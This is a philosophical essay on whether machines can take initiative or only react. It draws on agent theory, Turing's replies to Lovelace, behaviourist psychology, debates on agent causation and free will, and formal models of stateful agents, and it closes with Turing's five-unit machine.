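# Whether a machine can be proactive rather than merely reactive, and what the distinction means for strong AI

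## The question and its terms

In artificial intelligence (AI), a reactive machine acts in response to events, while a proactive machine acts towards a goal without waiting for an event to prompt it. Many people think this difference separates a clever tool from a real intelligence. A calculator answers when somebody presses its keys, whereas a person can start something unprompted. On this view, if machines can only ever react, they will never be intelligent in the way that people are, however skilfully they respond.

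The usual reply is that people do not start things out of nothing either. They act because of what they have seen, learned and inherited, and every human decision ultimately has causes outside the person. On this view, initiative is a reaction to distant causes, and a machine that reacts to causes distant enough has as much initiative as a person. Whether the reply works depends a good deal on what "initiative" and "reaction" mean, and people on both sides tend to switch meanings partway through the argument.

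### Agents, stimuli and what lies between

An agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. People, dogs, robots and many computer programs are agents in this sense. Some researchers think this definition is too broad. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found no agreement among them. They objected that a definition much like the one above covers every program, provided that receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Under their own definition, an agent must act over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect what it senses later through its actions. They admit that a thermostat meets this definition. An ordinary payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then sits idle until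 somebody calls it again.

"Stimulus" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, a stimulus is an outside event that the agent senses and that soon sets off an action, such as a doorbell, a red light or a typed question. In the wide sense, it is any earlier cause outside the agent that contributed to the action, however remote. A schoolteacher's remark can be a stimulus in this sense for something the pupil does thirty years later.

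An agent's internal state is whatever it carries from one moment to the next, such as a memory, a counter or a stored plan. In the standard picture, given in the textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, stimuli update this state, and the agent uses both the state and the stimuli to decide what to do. A purely reactive agent chooses each action from the present input alone, a condition that computer scientists can state formally. An indirect reaction is an action that traces back to outside causes only through internal state, learning or design. If the thirty-year-old remark has any effect, it is through an indirect reaction.

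### Proactive behaviour and initiative

The standard engineering account of proactive behaviour comes from *Intelligent agents*, a survey by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995). They list four properties of an agent in what they call the weak sense of the word. Autonomy means that the agent operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions and state. Social ability means that it communicates with other agents. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there. Pro-activeness means that agents "do not simply act in response to their environment" and can pursue goals "by taking the initiative".

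Wooldridge and Jennings treat reactivity and pro-activeness as two properties of the same agent, so a machine can be both reactive and proactive. Their word "simply" implies only that a proactive agent does more than respond to its environment, not that it acts independently of it. They define pro-activeness in terms of initiative but don't explain what initiative is. That may be harmless for engineers, who know roughly which behaviour they want, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts that a machine can take the initiative at all.

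In *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter, Wooldridge shows that goal-directed behavior alone is easy to build. Even a Pascal procedure is goal-directed. It has a pre-condition (what must be true when it starts) and a post-condition (what will be true when it finishes), and the post-condition is its goal. The procedure works well as long as the world doesn't change while it runs and the goal stays worth achieving. If either assumption fails, it carries on regardless or crashes. Wooldridge thinks purely reactive systems are not hard to build either. The hard part is building a system that sticks to a goal long enough to achieve it but drops it when circumstances change. He compares the two ways of failing to a manager who pushes on with a doomed project and one who keeps switching projects and finishes none. When he wrote the chapter, he considered the problem essentially open.

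Wooldridge describes a problem of balance, which an engineer could solve completely without showing that the machine begins anything of its own accord. "Proactive" and "initiative" therefore need separate definitions. An agent is proactive when it acts towards a goal without a present outside event that calls for the action. Initiative is the capacity to begin a course of action oneself, and the dispute is over whether this is ever more than indirect reaction.

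Strong AI has two largely unrelated meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in 1980 for the claim, quoted in the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Others use the term for a level of ability. *Stronger* (Craft, 2016) contrasts "narrow" AI, which is adept at only one task, with strong AI, a synthetic intelligence as flexible and adaptable as any human being. People now mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for this second meaning. A machine could in principle have that level of ability without having a mind, or have a simple mind and little ability. Neither definition mentions initiative, although initiative is supposed to be a mark of strong AI.

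### Four cases

A thermostat is the simplest agent in the literature. Wooldridge reduces it to two rules: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is all right, turn it off. The thermostat acts only on the present reading and has no memory, so it is purely reactive. It has a purpose of a sort, but one that belongs to somebody else. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) call this a "delegated goal" in *COMP310 Chapter 2*, a set of lecture slides, and class the thermostat as a trivial agent because its decisions are trivial.

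The next example is a backup program that copies a company's files every night at two, without anyone starting it or anything in the building having to change. Franklin and Graesser raise a similar case when they ask whether one rather loose definition would admit a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month. They don't answer the question. They do count a program named Sumpy as an agent. It lives in a file system, and one part of it makes backups. That part qualifies because it runs continuously and what it does affects what it will find there next. A program that wakes at two, copies everything and stops does not obviously meet that standard, though it is an agent in the broader sense, since it reads files and writes copies. Apparently two programs can do the same chore while only one is an agent in the stricter sense, and the difference does not depend on whether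 a human has to start them.

The third case is closer to what people hope for from a proactive machine. A software assistant with access to its user's calendar and mail warns her, without being asked to check, that a meeting she has accepted overlaps with the train she booked last month. Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with a similar scene, in which an email arrives to say that a conference has accepted the user's paper, and the assistant, "without prompting", begins to look into travel. No person prompted it, but the search for flights directly followed the email's arrival, so even this example of unprompted action begins with a stimulus in the narrow sense.

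A program also needs little sophistication to act unasked. Xbiff, a small Unix program, does so when it changes an icon on the screen to show that new mail has come in, and Wooldridge rates its decision-making as no more complicated than the thermostat's. The assistant goes further by putting two facts together, the meeting and the train, and connecting them with something its user would want to know.

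Last, a person who decides one day to learn the cello. Say that he is a bookkeeper of forty-six, that nobody in his family plays, that nobody suggested it, and that nothing which happened that week would explain it. Most people would call this initiative without a second thought. (He may well have heard a cello as a boy. In the wide sense of "stimulus" that could count, and then even the bookkeeper is reacting.)

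### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Doubt that machines can be proactive is older than electronic computers. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, planned but never completed a mechanical general-purpose computer called the Analytical Engine. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her translation of a memoir on the engine, with long notes of her own. In the last note she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could, she said, carry out any procedure that people knew how to write as instructions.

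Strictly, this remark is about originating something, not starting it. The backup program starts by itself every night but originates nothing. A student answering a set examination question may originate a proof that the examiner has never seen. Lovelace was concerned with mathematical truths, which she said the engine had no power of anticipating. The second half of her remark still led to the complaint about initiative, because if a person ordered everything a machine does, then it seems that the person started it.

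The mathematician Alan Turing answered this line of thought three times in four years. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) considers several versions of it. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. This reply defends the machine by questioning human originality, and it comes close to the view that all initiative is indirect reaction. He thought a better version was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out what to expect of them, or had done so in a hurry and got it wrong. To the retort that the surprise comes from the human's own creative act and is no credit to the machine, he answered that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the source is a person,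 a book or a machine. He suspected that the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that anyone given a fact immediately has all its consequences in mind.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks that writing the orders means knowing the outcome. It does much less to establish initiative, because surprise depends on the person watching. The backup program may startle a new night watchman when the disks start up at two, but nobody would credit it with initiative for that. And a man who decides to learn the cello has still made a decision, even if his wife could see it coming for years.

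Later in the same paper, Turing used an image that fits the complaint about initiative better than Lovelace's own words do. A person can inject an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond and then go quiet, "like a piano string struck by a hammer". He also used the image of an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters the pile from outside, it causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and keeps growing if it is above. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical but a few are supercritical, so that one idea may lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, though he did not claim that this was a convincing argument. Even if a machine could be, a supercritical pile still needs a neutron from outside to start the disturbance. Turing's question was how large a response an input can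 produce, so a person who holds that machines never act without input could accept everything he said here.

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he also named initiative as something intelligence needs in addition to discipline, Turing considered the claim that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects that of its maker. He wrote that this is like crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but would not claim the results unless he had actually communicated them. One reason to take the comparison seriously, given in his 1950 paper, is that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

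Turing's fullest answer to Lovelace came in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He agreed with her that a machine can do what we know how to order. In the computing of his day, a mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance, and the less doubt about what would happen, the better. But he rejected the stronger claim that her readers are tempted to make by adding the word "only" to her sentence, that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order. He accepted that a machine can only do what we order, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he thought we need not know what our orders will lead to, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

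This seems right about credit, since a programmer cannot claim a proof she never thought of. The comparison with a teacher is weaker on who starts the work. A child already wants things before meeting a teacher, whereas a machine's maker has to supply its wants (if it has any) along with everything else. Pupils also work on what the teacher sets. Turing's 1950 example was a machine that accepts everything its teacher says as true and is built to start its homework when the teacher says "Do your homework now". What the machine finds out may be its own discovery, but it did not choose the subject or when to start.

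Turing included "have initiative" in his list of things that people say no machine will ever do. He remarked that people usually offer no support for such claims and are generalising from the machines they have seen. He then addressed several items on the list individually, but not initiative.

### Three questions in one word

The complaint is hard to answer partly because it treats three questions as one: what starts an action, what the action is for, and who set that aim.

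An action's trigger is the event that determines when it starts. A trigger may explain very little. For example, the bookkeeper's alarm clock determines when he gets up to practise the cello, but it has nothing to do with why he owns one.

An action's purpose is separate from what starts it. Wooldridge's Pascal procedure has a goal but does nothing towards it until something calls it. It is also easy to read aims into things. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that we can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because everybody already has a simpler one.

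Wooldridge defines an agent as a system that acts to meet its "design objectives", so the designer sets the aim. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to pursue its "own agenda" but allow that another agent may have built that agenda in. Neither definition requires a self-generated goal, meaning one the agent formed itself and was not given for the task. The backup program can start at two without anybody's help, but its aim came entirely from whoever installed it. The assistant is a harder case, because its user never asked for a warning about the train, though somebody presumably built it to be useful to her.

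## The argument that every action is a response to a stimulus

The usual reply, that people only react too, rests on a general argument about causes. This argument turns up in online discussions of AI, mostly in fragments. In one exchange, a commenter proposed calling an AI system's action spontaneous only if nobody could trace it to the prompt or the training data, and admitted that this would be hard to show because it meant proving a negative. The other commenter answered that nobody holds people to that standard, and that you can plausibly trace everything a person measurably does to past experience, which is the person's training data.

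In an older exchange, two commenters discussed whether a machine that came up with new mathematical definitions would be showing initiative. One thought it would, provided it did so out of curiosity and not because somebody had set it the task. The other asked about a graduate student who works on a thesis problem because her adviser told her to. The first didn't count that as initiative. The other then asked about a student who brings her adviser a problem of her own, but who has heard from a very young age that she should do mathematics. The first commenter was unsure and said you could argue it either way.

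The student seems to lose her initiative once somebody looks far enough into her past. The same thing would happen to anyone. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Every action has causes.
2. If an agent has not always existed, the causes of its actions eventually lead back outside it.
3. A cause outside the agent is a stimulus.
4. So every action is a response to a stimulus.
5. So initiative is nothing more than indirect reaction.

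Step 2 applies even to a student who says she simply likes algebra. Her liking has causes too, and any that date from before she existed were outside her. Steps 1 and 2 are both open to doubt, since a pure chance event inside an agent would have no cause to trace, and some philosophers think agents can start causal chains themselves. But the argument has a problem even if both steps are true.

### Where the argument changes meaning

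The problem is in step 3, where "stimulus" can have the narrow sense, as with a doorbell, or the wide one. Many outside causes are not stimuli in the narrow sense. The student never sensed the genes she inherited, and what her parents told her about mathematics when she was four did not set off a thesis soon afterwards. Step 3 is therefore false in the narrow sense, and step 4 is unsupported.

Step 4 might still be true. Perhaps every action has a recent trigger that a careful enough observer would find. But that is an empirical claim about particular occasions, and nobody can establish it by tracing causes back to childhood. Nobody has tested it for most of what people do. Machines that run with no input count against it, as do the spontaneous movements of flies and people.

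In the wide sense, which includes remote causes, step 3 is true by definition, and step 4 follows if the first two steps are right. But "response" then means little more than "effect". The thermostat's click, the backup at two in the morning, the warning about the train and the bookkeeper's first cello lesson are all responses in this sense, so step 4 cannot be used to tell which of them show initiative.

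Step 5 sounds deflating only because "reaction" brings to mind a doorbell and somebody getting up to answer it. That picture belongs to the narrow sense. (Nearly every word a person uses came from somebody else, but nobody concludes that all conversation is quotation.)

A critic who says that machines merely react because everything they do goes back to programmers and data is describing something that is also true of people. A defender of machines can't use distant causes to show that they have as much initiative as people, since landslides have distant causes too. The argument does defeat the first commenter's standard if its causal premises hold. In that case, no person has ever performed an action with no outside origin, so the lack of such actions can't be what separates machines from people.

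### Dewey, Skinner and Chomsky

Psychologists debated this argument long before anyone applied it to computers. In the 1890s, many hoped to base psychology on the reflex arc, in which a sensation triggers some internal process that produces a movement. In the stock example, a child sees a candle. The light is a stimulus to grasp the flame, and the burn is a stimulus to pull the hand back.

The American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), accepted this as a rough practical description but thought it started in the wrong place. The child is already looking, and the movements of head and eyes help to determine what the child sees. Sight then guides the hand, while the reaching keeps the eyes on the candle. After the burn, the child sees a light that means pain. Each movement changes the next sensation, so Dewey thought the process was a circuit, not an arc.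 He also argued that a sudden loud noise is a different experience for somebody reading a book than for somebody keeping watch in a dark place on a lonely night, because what the person was doing beforehand helps to determine what the stimulus is.

Dewey also found no physical difference that makes one part of the process a stimulus and another a response. From nerve ending to muscle there is only a continuous redistribution of moving mass, as when a log burns or a house falls down. We can pick out a stimulus and a response only by the part each plays in reaching some end. Without that reference, he wrote, we have only "antecedent and consequent". Someone who uses "stimulus" in the wide sense, tracing an action back through childhood and the genes to events before birth, is following antecedents and consequents. Calling the earliest of those events a stimulus gives it a part in an activity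 that had not yet begun.

Dewey also complained that the reflex arc leaves behaviour as "a series of jerks", each of which must come either from the environment or from some inexplicable spontaneity within. People often assume the same two options for machines. His paper shows that "stimulus" is a poor name for outside causes in general. It does not show, and he did not claim, that behaviour lacks outside causes, since the loud noise still had a source. Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc* that cognitive scientists still use Dewey's paper frequently.

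The behaviourist B. F. Skinner denied step 4 in the narrow sense, although he wanted to explain behaviour without appeal to an inner self. Replying to the physiologists Konorski and Miller, Skinner (1937) divided behaviour into two kinds. A respondent is a response that a specific stimulus elicits, as a cinder in the eye makes the lid close. An operant occurs with no eliciting stimulus at work at the time. An experimenter can make a dog flex its leg by giving it a shock, but Skinner knew of no stimulus that would make an untrained rat press a lever, so he had to wait for the rat to do it. If it never did, he could reward the rat for going near the lever, then for lifting its nose towards it, then for touching it, and so build up the press from behaviour that the rat already produced.

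Many writers of the time assumed that every such action had an eliciting stimulus that nobody had found yet. Skinner (1966), in *The Behavior of Organisms*, first published in 1938, called this "an unsatisfactory appeal to ignorance". He suspected that a fear of spontaneity, and of the freedom it seems to imply, motivated most of the search for hidden stimuli. He wrote that spontaneous behaviour has originating forces, but that they are not in the environment.

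Skinner still did not believe in free will. He thought that operants were as lawful as reflexes, and he measured how their rate rose and fell with hunger and reward. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 7*, stimuli are always acting on an organism, but their connection with operant behaviour is unlike their connection with a reflex. A rat may learn to press a lever only when a light is on, because that is when pressing brings food, but on Skinner's account the light does not elicit the press. Some later psychologists think he drew the distinction in the wrong place, and Domjan (2016), in *Elicited versus emitted behavior*, argued that it was time to abandon it. Perhaps it is, but that alone would not save step 4, which requires an outside event behind each separate action.

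Skinner's later book *Verbal Behavior* extended his method to speech, where the linguist Noam Chomsky thought the word "stimulus" no longer referred to anything an observer could check. If someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner's explanation was that subtle properties of the painting controlled the remark. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, asked what would follow if the viewer had said instead that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or had asked whether anyone remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting controlled that remark. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response", Chomsky wrote. Skinner also treated a proper name as a response controlled by the person or thing it names, but Chomsky observed that he had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without being in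 contact with either.

Kenneth MacCorquodale, a behaviourist who answered the review in 1970, said that Skinner had been offering a hypothesis for others to test. That seems a fair description of the project, but to test the hypothesis, somebody has to be able to identify the stimulus before the viewer speaks. The same requirement applies to the friend who insists that something must have prompted the bookkeeper. The friend suggests a tune on the radio only after hearing about the cello, and would have suggested a wall if the bookkeeper had taken up bricklaying instead.

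Chomsky described a dilemma much like the one in step 3. If every physical event that reaches an organism is a stimulus, and everything the organism does is a response, then psychologists have not shown that behaviour follows laws. If events and actions count as stimuli and responses only when a law connects them, behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what the organism does no longer counts as behaviour. Chomsky thought Skinner relied on the strict definition to make his account rigorous, then switched to the loose one to apply it widely.

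Chomsky accepted that behaviour depends on past input. He wrote that anyone who studies the causes of behaviour will try to describe how an organism's present response depends on the history of its inputs, and that this is "nothing more than the definition of his problem". People disagree about how complicated the dependence is and how much the organism contributes to it. He expected the same of a complex machine, whose behaviour nobody could predict from its inputs without also knowing its internal structure. If he is right, step 4 in its wide sense is roughly where an inquiry into initiative starts. It means only that some function relates past inputs to present actions, and that function could be as simple as a thermostat's or as complex as Mozart's.

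### Can an agent start a causal chain?

Aristotle did not think that anything moves itself in the strict sense, because whatever causes a motion must be distinct from what it moves. He applied this even to animals, which look like an obvious exception to steps 1 and 2 because a dog gets up by itself while a stone needs a push. *Physics* compares an animal to a ship, in which the part that causes the motion is separate from the part that undergoes it. The animal as a whole moves itself only in the sense that one part of it moves another.

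The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) sets out the mechanism Aristotle proposed for animal movement. The animal becomes aware of something it desires. Its body then warms or cools, which is the physical side of desire, and this reaction drives the limbs. The process starts with the awareness rather than the external object. In simple cases the awareness is perception, but memory, anticipation or thought can take its place, so an animal can set off after something out of sight. Aristotle also compared animals' movements to those of automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases the levers and the strings produce the rest of the motion.

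This gives animals a good deal of initiative, but Aristotle limited it in Book VIII of the *Physics*. Even at rest, an animal is growing, breathing and digesting, and the air and other things that enter its body cause these changes. It sleeps while it digests its food, then wakes and moves itself when the nourishment has spread through its body. Aristotle concluded that the first principle of this motion is "originally derived from outside". He needed this conclusion to show that creatures that stop and start cannot account for the unceasing motion of the universe. His argument is also the step 2 argument, made more than two thousand years earlier, with food as the outside cause.

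Other philosophers have argued that people can begin an action rather than only respond to earlier causes. Thomas Reid, in eighteenth-century Scotland, thought that people have an active power to bring things about. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm developed the idea in a lecture on responsibility, *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). Suppose that one man shoots another. If the shooter is responsible, Chisholm argued, he had the power not to fire, so nothing outside his power can have caused him to do it. For Chisholm, this ruled out the shooter's own beliefs and desires as the cause just as much as a second man forcing his finger onto the trigger. He compared a weak-willed man overcome by desire to a badly built dam broken by a flood, and held that neither is responsible. But if nothing at all caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it either.

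Chisholm thought the only possibility left was that the man himself, and not another event, causes at least one event in the action, presumably one in the brain. He called this immanent causation, in contrast to transeunt causation, in which one event causes another. For example, a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, muscles move the hand, and the muscles move because of an earlier event that the man caused. On this view each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved", which would break the chain in step 2.

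Chisholm considered two objections. The first was that people don't do anything to their brains, and may not even know they have them. He replied that a man who picks up a staff also moves air and shadows without knowing it, and could make something happen in his brain in the same way. The harder objection was that nothing seems to distinguish the man's causing a brain event from the event's just happening. A further event in him can't make the difference, because that event would need a cause as well. Chisholm answered that the difference is simply whether the man caused the event, and that he caused it without doing anything else to cause it. He added that nobody can say much more about how one event causes another. Reid had even suggested that people get their idea of a cause from experiencing their own power to produce effects.

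I don't think the comparison with ordinary causation supports Chisholm as much as he wanted. An engineer can find out whether a flood broke a dam by looking at what happens to similar dams without a flood, but it is hard to see what observation could show whether a man caused an event in his brain or the event merely occurred there.

 

Chisholm later withdrew the claim that causation by agents is irreducible and decided that it was a kind of causation by events. Others still defend agent causation but make a weaker claim. Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, prefers "not wholly moved movers" to "unmoved movers". Botham holds that nothing can cause a person's directly free action, but that other things may contribute causally to it. If outside things contribute, a free action still has stimuli in the wide sense, which requires only a contribution. These philosophers reject the word "only"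 in the claim that initiative is only indirect reaction. To justify that word, step 1 would have to be that earlier events fully account for every action, which is much stronger than the claim that every action has causes.

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), starts from animals rather than moral responsibility. She thinks that to act is to settle something, such as whether one's leg will move now, and that it must have been open until then. If the past had already fixed every movement, the animal would have nothing left to settle, and so nothing would be an action. On her view agency is much more common than on Chisholm's, since many animals have it without being responsible for anything. A determinist can reply that the animal settles the matter when its perceptions and wants combine to produce the movement, even if somebody with complete knowledge could have predicted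 the result. The two sides disagree about whether settling something requires that it could have gone otherwise with exactly the same past, and observing how animals behave cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Strawson's regress

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), Galen Strawson argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do, in the sense of being its final source, whether or not the past fixes it. People act as they do, in the circumstances, because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person would have to be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in the mental respects that matter. She would have to have chosen to be that way, but she could only have chosen it on the basis of preferences and principles she already had. To be responsible for those, she would have had to choose them too, on the basis of still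 earlier ones, and nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices. Adding chance doesn't help, because a person is not responsible for how a chance event turns out.

Agent causalists reply that the way a person is may incline her to act without determining what she does. Strawson can ask why she acted one way rather than another. If her reasons explain it, the regress starts again with those reasons, and if nothing explains it, what she did seems to be a matter of luck. Robert Kane, in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), tries to stop the regress at certain undetermined choices. Someone torn between ambition and conscience is trying to act on both, so whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do and had reasons to do. These choices also help form her character. Kane's account explains why either outcome would be hers, but it doesn't obviously explain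 why she is the ultimate source of the one that occurred.

Compatibilists, who think that free action is possible even if earlier events determine everything, usually reject the standard instead. They see no reason why being the source of an action should require being the source of oneself. Daniel Dennett, in *Elbow Room* (1984), warned that anyone who defines the self narrowly enough can treat almost anything as external to it. If the bookkeeper's tastes, memories and habits of thought all count as things that happened to him, there is nothing left of him that could contribute to what he does.

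This reply doesn't challenge Strawson's conclusion about *ultimate* sources, which seems right. But that conclusion supports step 5 less than one might expect, because Strawson's first premise is that people act because of the way they are, and a person who does so need not be responding to any present event. Someone who is not the ultimate source of her character can still be the one who organises the strike. The regress applies equally to machines and people, and it will come up again in the discussion of where an agent's goals come from.

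### Triggers and structure

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) offers a way to accept outside causes without treating them all as stimuli. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a switch, and the furnace comes on. Dretske calls the fall in temperature the triggering cause. It explains why the furnace came on at that moment. The structuring cause is an electrician's wiring of the thermostat to the furnace, perhaps years earlier. It explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace and not, say, the garage lights, but it doesn't explain why the furnace came on at a particular moment.

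The thermostat's trigger is a stimulus in the narrow sense, while the electrician's work is one only in the wide sense. Calling both stimuli hides the fact that they explain different things. Dretske was most interested in cases where the structuring cause is learning. An animal that learns from experience is, in effect, rewired by the results of its earlier actions, and what its internal states indicate about the world then helps explain why they move its body as they do. He thought this was how an animal could come to act for reasons of its own, whereas the thermostat's wiring reflects only the electrician's reasons.

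Dretske's position lies between Chisholm's and the five-step argument. Learning also has causes that lead back outside the animal, so on his account no agent is an unmoved mover. But how those causes shaped the animal matters a great deal. Two agents may respond differently to the same trigger because of what each has learned, so the trigger explains very little of the difference between them. One weakness is that someone else can design what an agent learns, just as they can design its wiring. A dog trainer may know exactly which habits she is teaching, and it is not clear that the dog's reasons for sitting are any more its own than the thermostat's.

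The distinction between reacting and pursuing a goal also holds when there is clearly a stimulus. Katja Grace, who writes about AI and human decision-making, separates reflexive responses from agentic ones. Suppose a song comes on and makes you sad. A reflexive response is to be sad, stare into space and think less of your life until something happier comes on. An agentic response to the same song is to decide whether being sad suits what you are trying to do, and to change the playlist if it doesn't. In the second case you are still pursuing your own goals and using the song as information.

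In Grace's sense, a reflexive response can be thoughtful rather than emotional. Somebody who meets an argument online and immediately builds a careful counterargument may be thinking hard, but the response is still reflexive if none of that thought goes into whether answering is worth the time. The agentic response is often to do nothing, because most nearby events don't change what is best to do next. Measuring initiative by counting unprompted actions would therefore miss many agentic responses. For example, on Grace's account, an assistant that correctly leaves its user alone after reading forty emails has responded well to every one of them.

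She also notices that people can build their own reflexes. A listener who decided months ago that a certain song always ruins his day may now skip it almost without thinking. The opening bars trigger the skip because of that earlier decision.

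## How memory and clocks let a machine act without new input

The listener skips the song only because he remembers his earlier decision. A machine with memory can likewise act on more than its current sensor input. If it also has a clock, it can do something new while nothing around it changes.

### Agents with and without state

In his textbook chapter on agents, Wooldridge describes a purely reactive agent with a single function:

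action: S → A

S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. A function gives one output for each input, so the agent does the same thing whenever its environment is in the same state. The thermostat's action does not depend on how cold the room was an hour ago.

Machines like this can still behave in interesting ways. In *Stimulus–Response Agents*, a textbook chapter, Nils Nilsson gives the example of Grey Walter's *Machina speculatrix*, an early wheeled robot with photocells and two vacuum tubes that moved towards moderate light and avoided bright light. A purely reactive machine can also move without waiting for something to happen, because its function has an output for every state of the environment, including darkness and silence, and that output could be "drive forwards". But the machine can't change what it does while its surroundings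 stay the same.

For an agent with state, Wooldridge uses three functions:

see: S → P

next: I × P → I

action: I → A

P is the set of percepts (the inputs the agent's sensors can deliver), and I is the set of the agent's internal states. At each step the agent receives a percept, combines it with its current internal state to produce a new state, and chooses an action based on that new state. A percept can therefore affect what the agent does only by changing the agent's internal state.

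The vacuum-cleaner world in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 1995, is a toy example that shows the difference. It has two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. A purely reactive cleaner sucks if there is dirt and otherwise moves to the other square, so if both squares are clean, it goes back and forth forever.

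Suppose the cleaner has a counter and a record of the squares it has found clean. It finds A clean, moves to B, finds that clean too, and stops. From then on it receives the same percept, "B, clean", at every step, and each time the next function adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches sixty, the cleaner goes back to check A, although nothing in the room has prompted it to move. A purely reactive cleaner couldn't do this, because it would have to respond to the sixtieth percept exactly as it did to the first.

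An agent with internal state could vary its actions even with no working senses. Wooldridge points out that a thermostat receives the same percept whether or not John Major is Prime Minister, so it can't tell those two states of the world apart. In the extreme case, an agent has only one possible percept and can't tell any states of the world apart. If such an agent is purely reactive, it can only repeat a single action. If it has internal state, it could play a tune, because the function that updates its state can still move it from each internal state to a different one.

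### Why every agent is a function of its history

Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour from the outside with what they call the agent function:

f: P* → A

P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, so the function gives an action for everything the agent may have perceived so far. Russell and Norvig print the start of a table of this function for the vacuum cleaner, listing single percepts first, then pairs, then triples. There are four possible percepts, so a complete table for the first ten steps would need nearly 1.4 million lines, but a short program can produce the same behaviour.

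Wooldridge uses a similar function and observes that internal state adds nothing to what an agent can do, because for every agent with state there is a history-based agent that behaves identically. It isn't hard to see why. If you know the initial state and the first percept, you can work out the second state, and by repeating this you can work out the latest state and the action. (An agent that chooses partly at random would need a table of probabilities instead.)

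Any agent, including the cleaner with a counter, can be described as a function from what it has perceived to what it does, but this doesn't prove mathematically that every action is a response. The description follows from the notation, which assigns a percept to every step, whether or not anything happened, and makes percepts the only inputs that determine the action. The agent's own design isn't an input because it determines the function.

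The agent with one percept receives the same input at every step, so its histories can differ only in length. For this agent, "responding to its history" can only mean responding to the number of steps that have passed, for example by doing one thing after ten steps and another after twenty.

Two agents with the same agent function can also work differently inside. By the time the cleaner goes back to A, fifty-nine of its sixty identical percepts are in the past, and only the counter still records them. If somebody resets the counter at fifty-nine, the cleaner will stay where it is, even though it has perceived the same things as before. Its history affects what it does only through its current state, so its action is an indirect reaction.

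Acting unprompted is an ordinary feature of software, and programmers have long called software that does this an active object. Wooldridge quotes a definition of an active object as one with its own thread of control (its own running sequence of instructions), so it can do something without another object operating on it, whereas a passive object changes only when something acts on it. He considers active objects essentially agents, except that they need not be able to behave flexibly.

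### Turing's five-unit machine

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described machines he called unorganised because their builder connects simple units more or less at random. Each unit is in state 0 or 1 and has two inputs, which come from the outputs of other units or from its own. Time passes in steps called moments. At each moment, a unit becomes 0 if both its inputs were 1 at the previous moment, and otherwise becomes 1.

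His example has five units. The table gives the wiring and six successive conditions of the machine.

| Unit | Inputs from units | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 | Moment 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

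At moment 1, units 3 and 4 are at 0 and the rest are at 1. Only unit 5 has two inputs at 1, from unit 2 and from itself, so at moment 2 it becomes 0 and all the others become 1. Units 1 and 4 now have two inputs at 1, so they become 0 at moment 3. At moment 4, units 1, 2 and 5 are at 0. At moment 5, only unit 4 is at 0. At moment 6, the machine returns to its condition at moment 4. Because the rule gives each condition only one successor, the machine will alternate between these two conditions for as long as it runs. It reaches this cycle, which has a period of two, after three moments.

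No data entered the machine after it started, yet its state kept changing. A lamp attached to unit 1 would flash on and off indefinitely, so the changes could also have an effect outside the machine.

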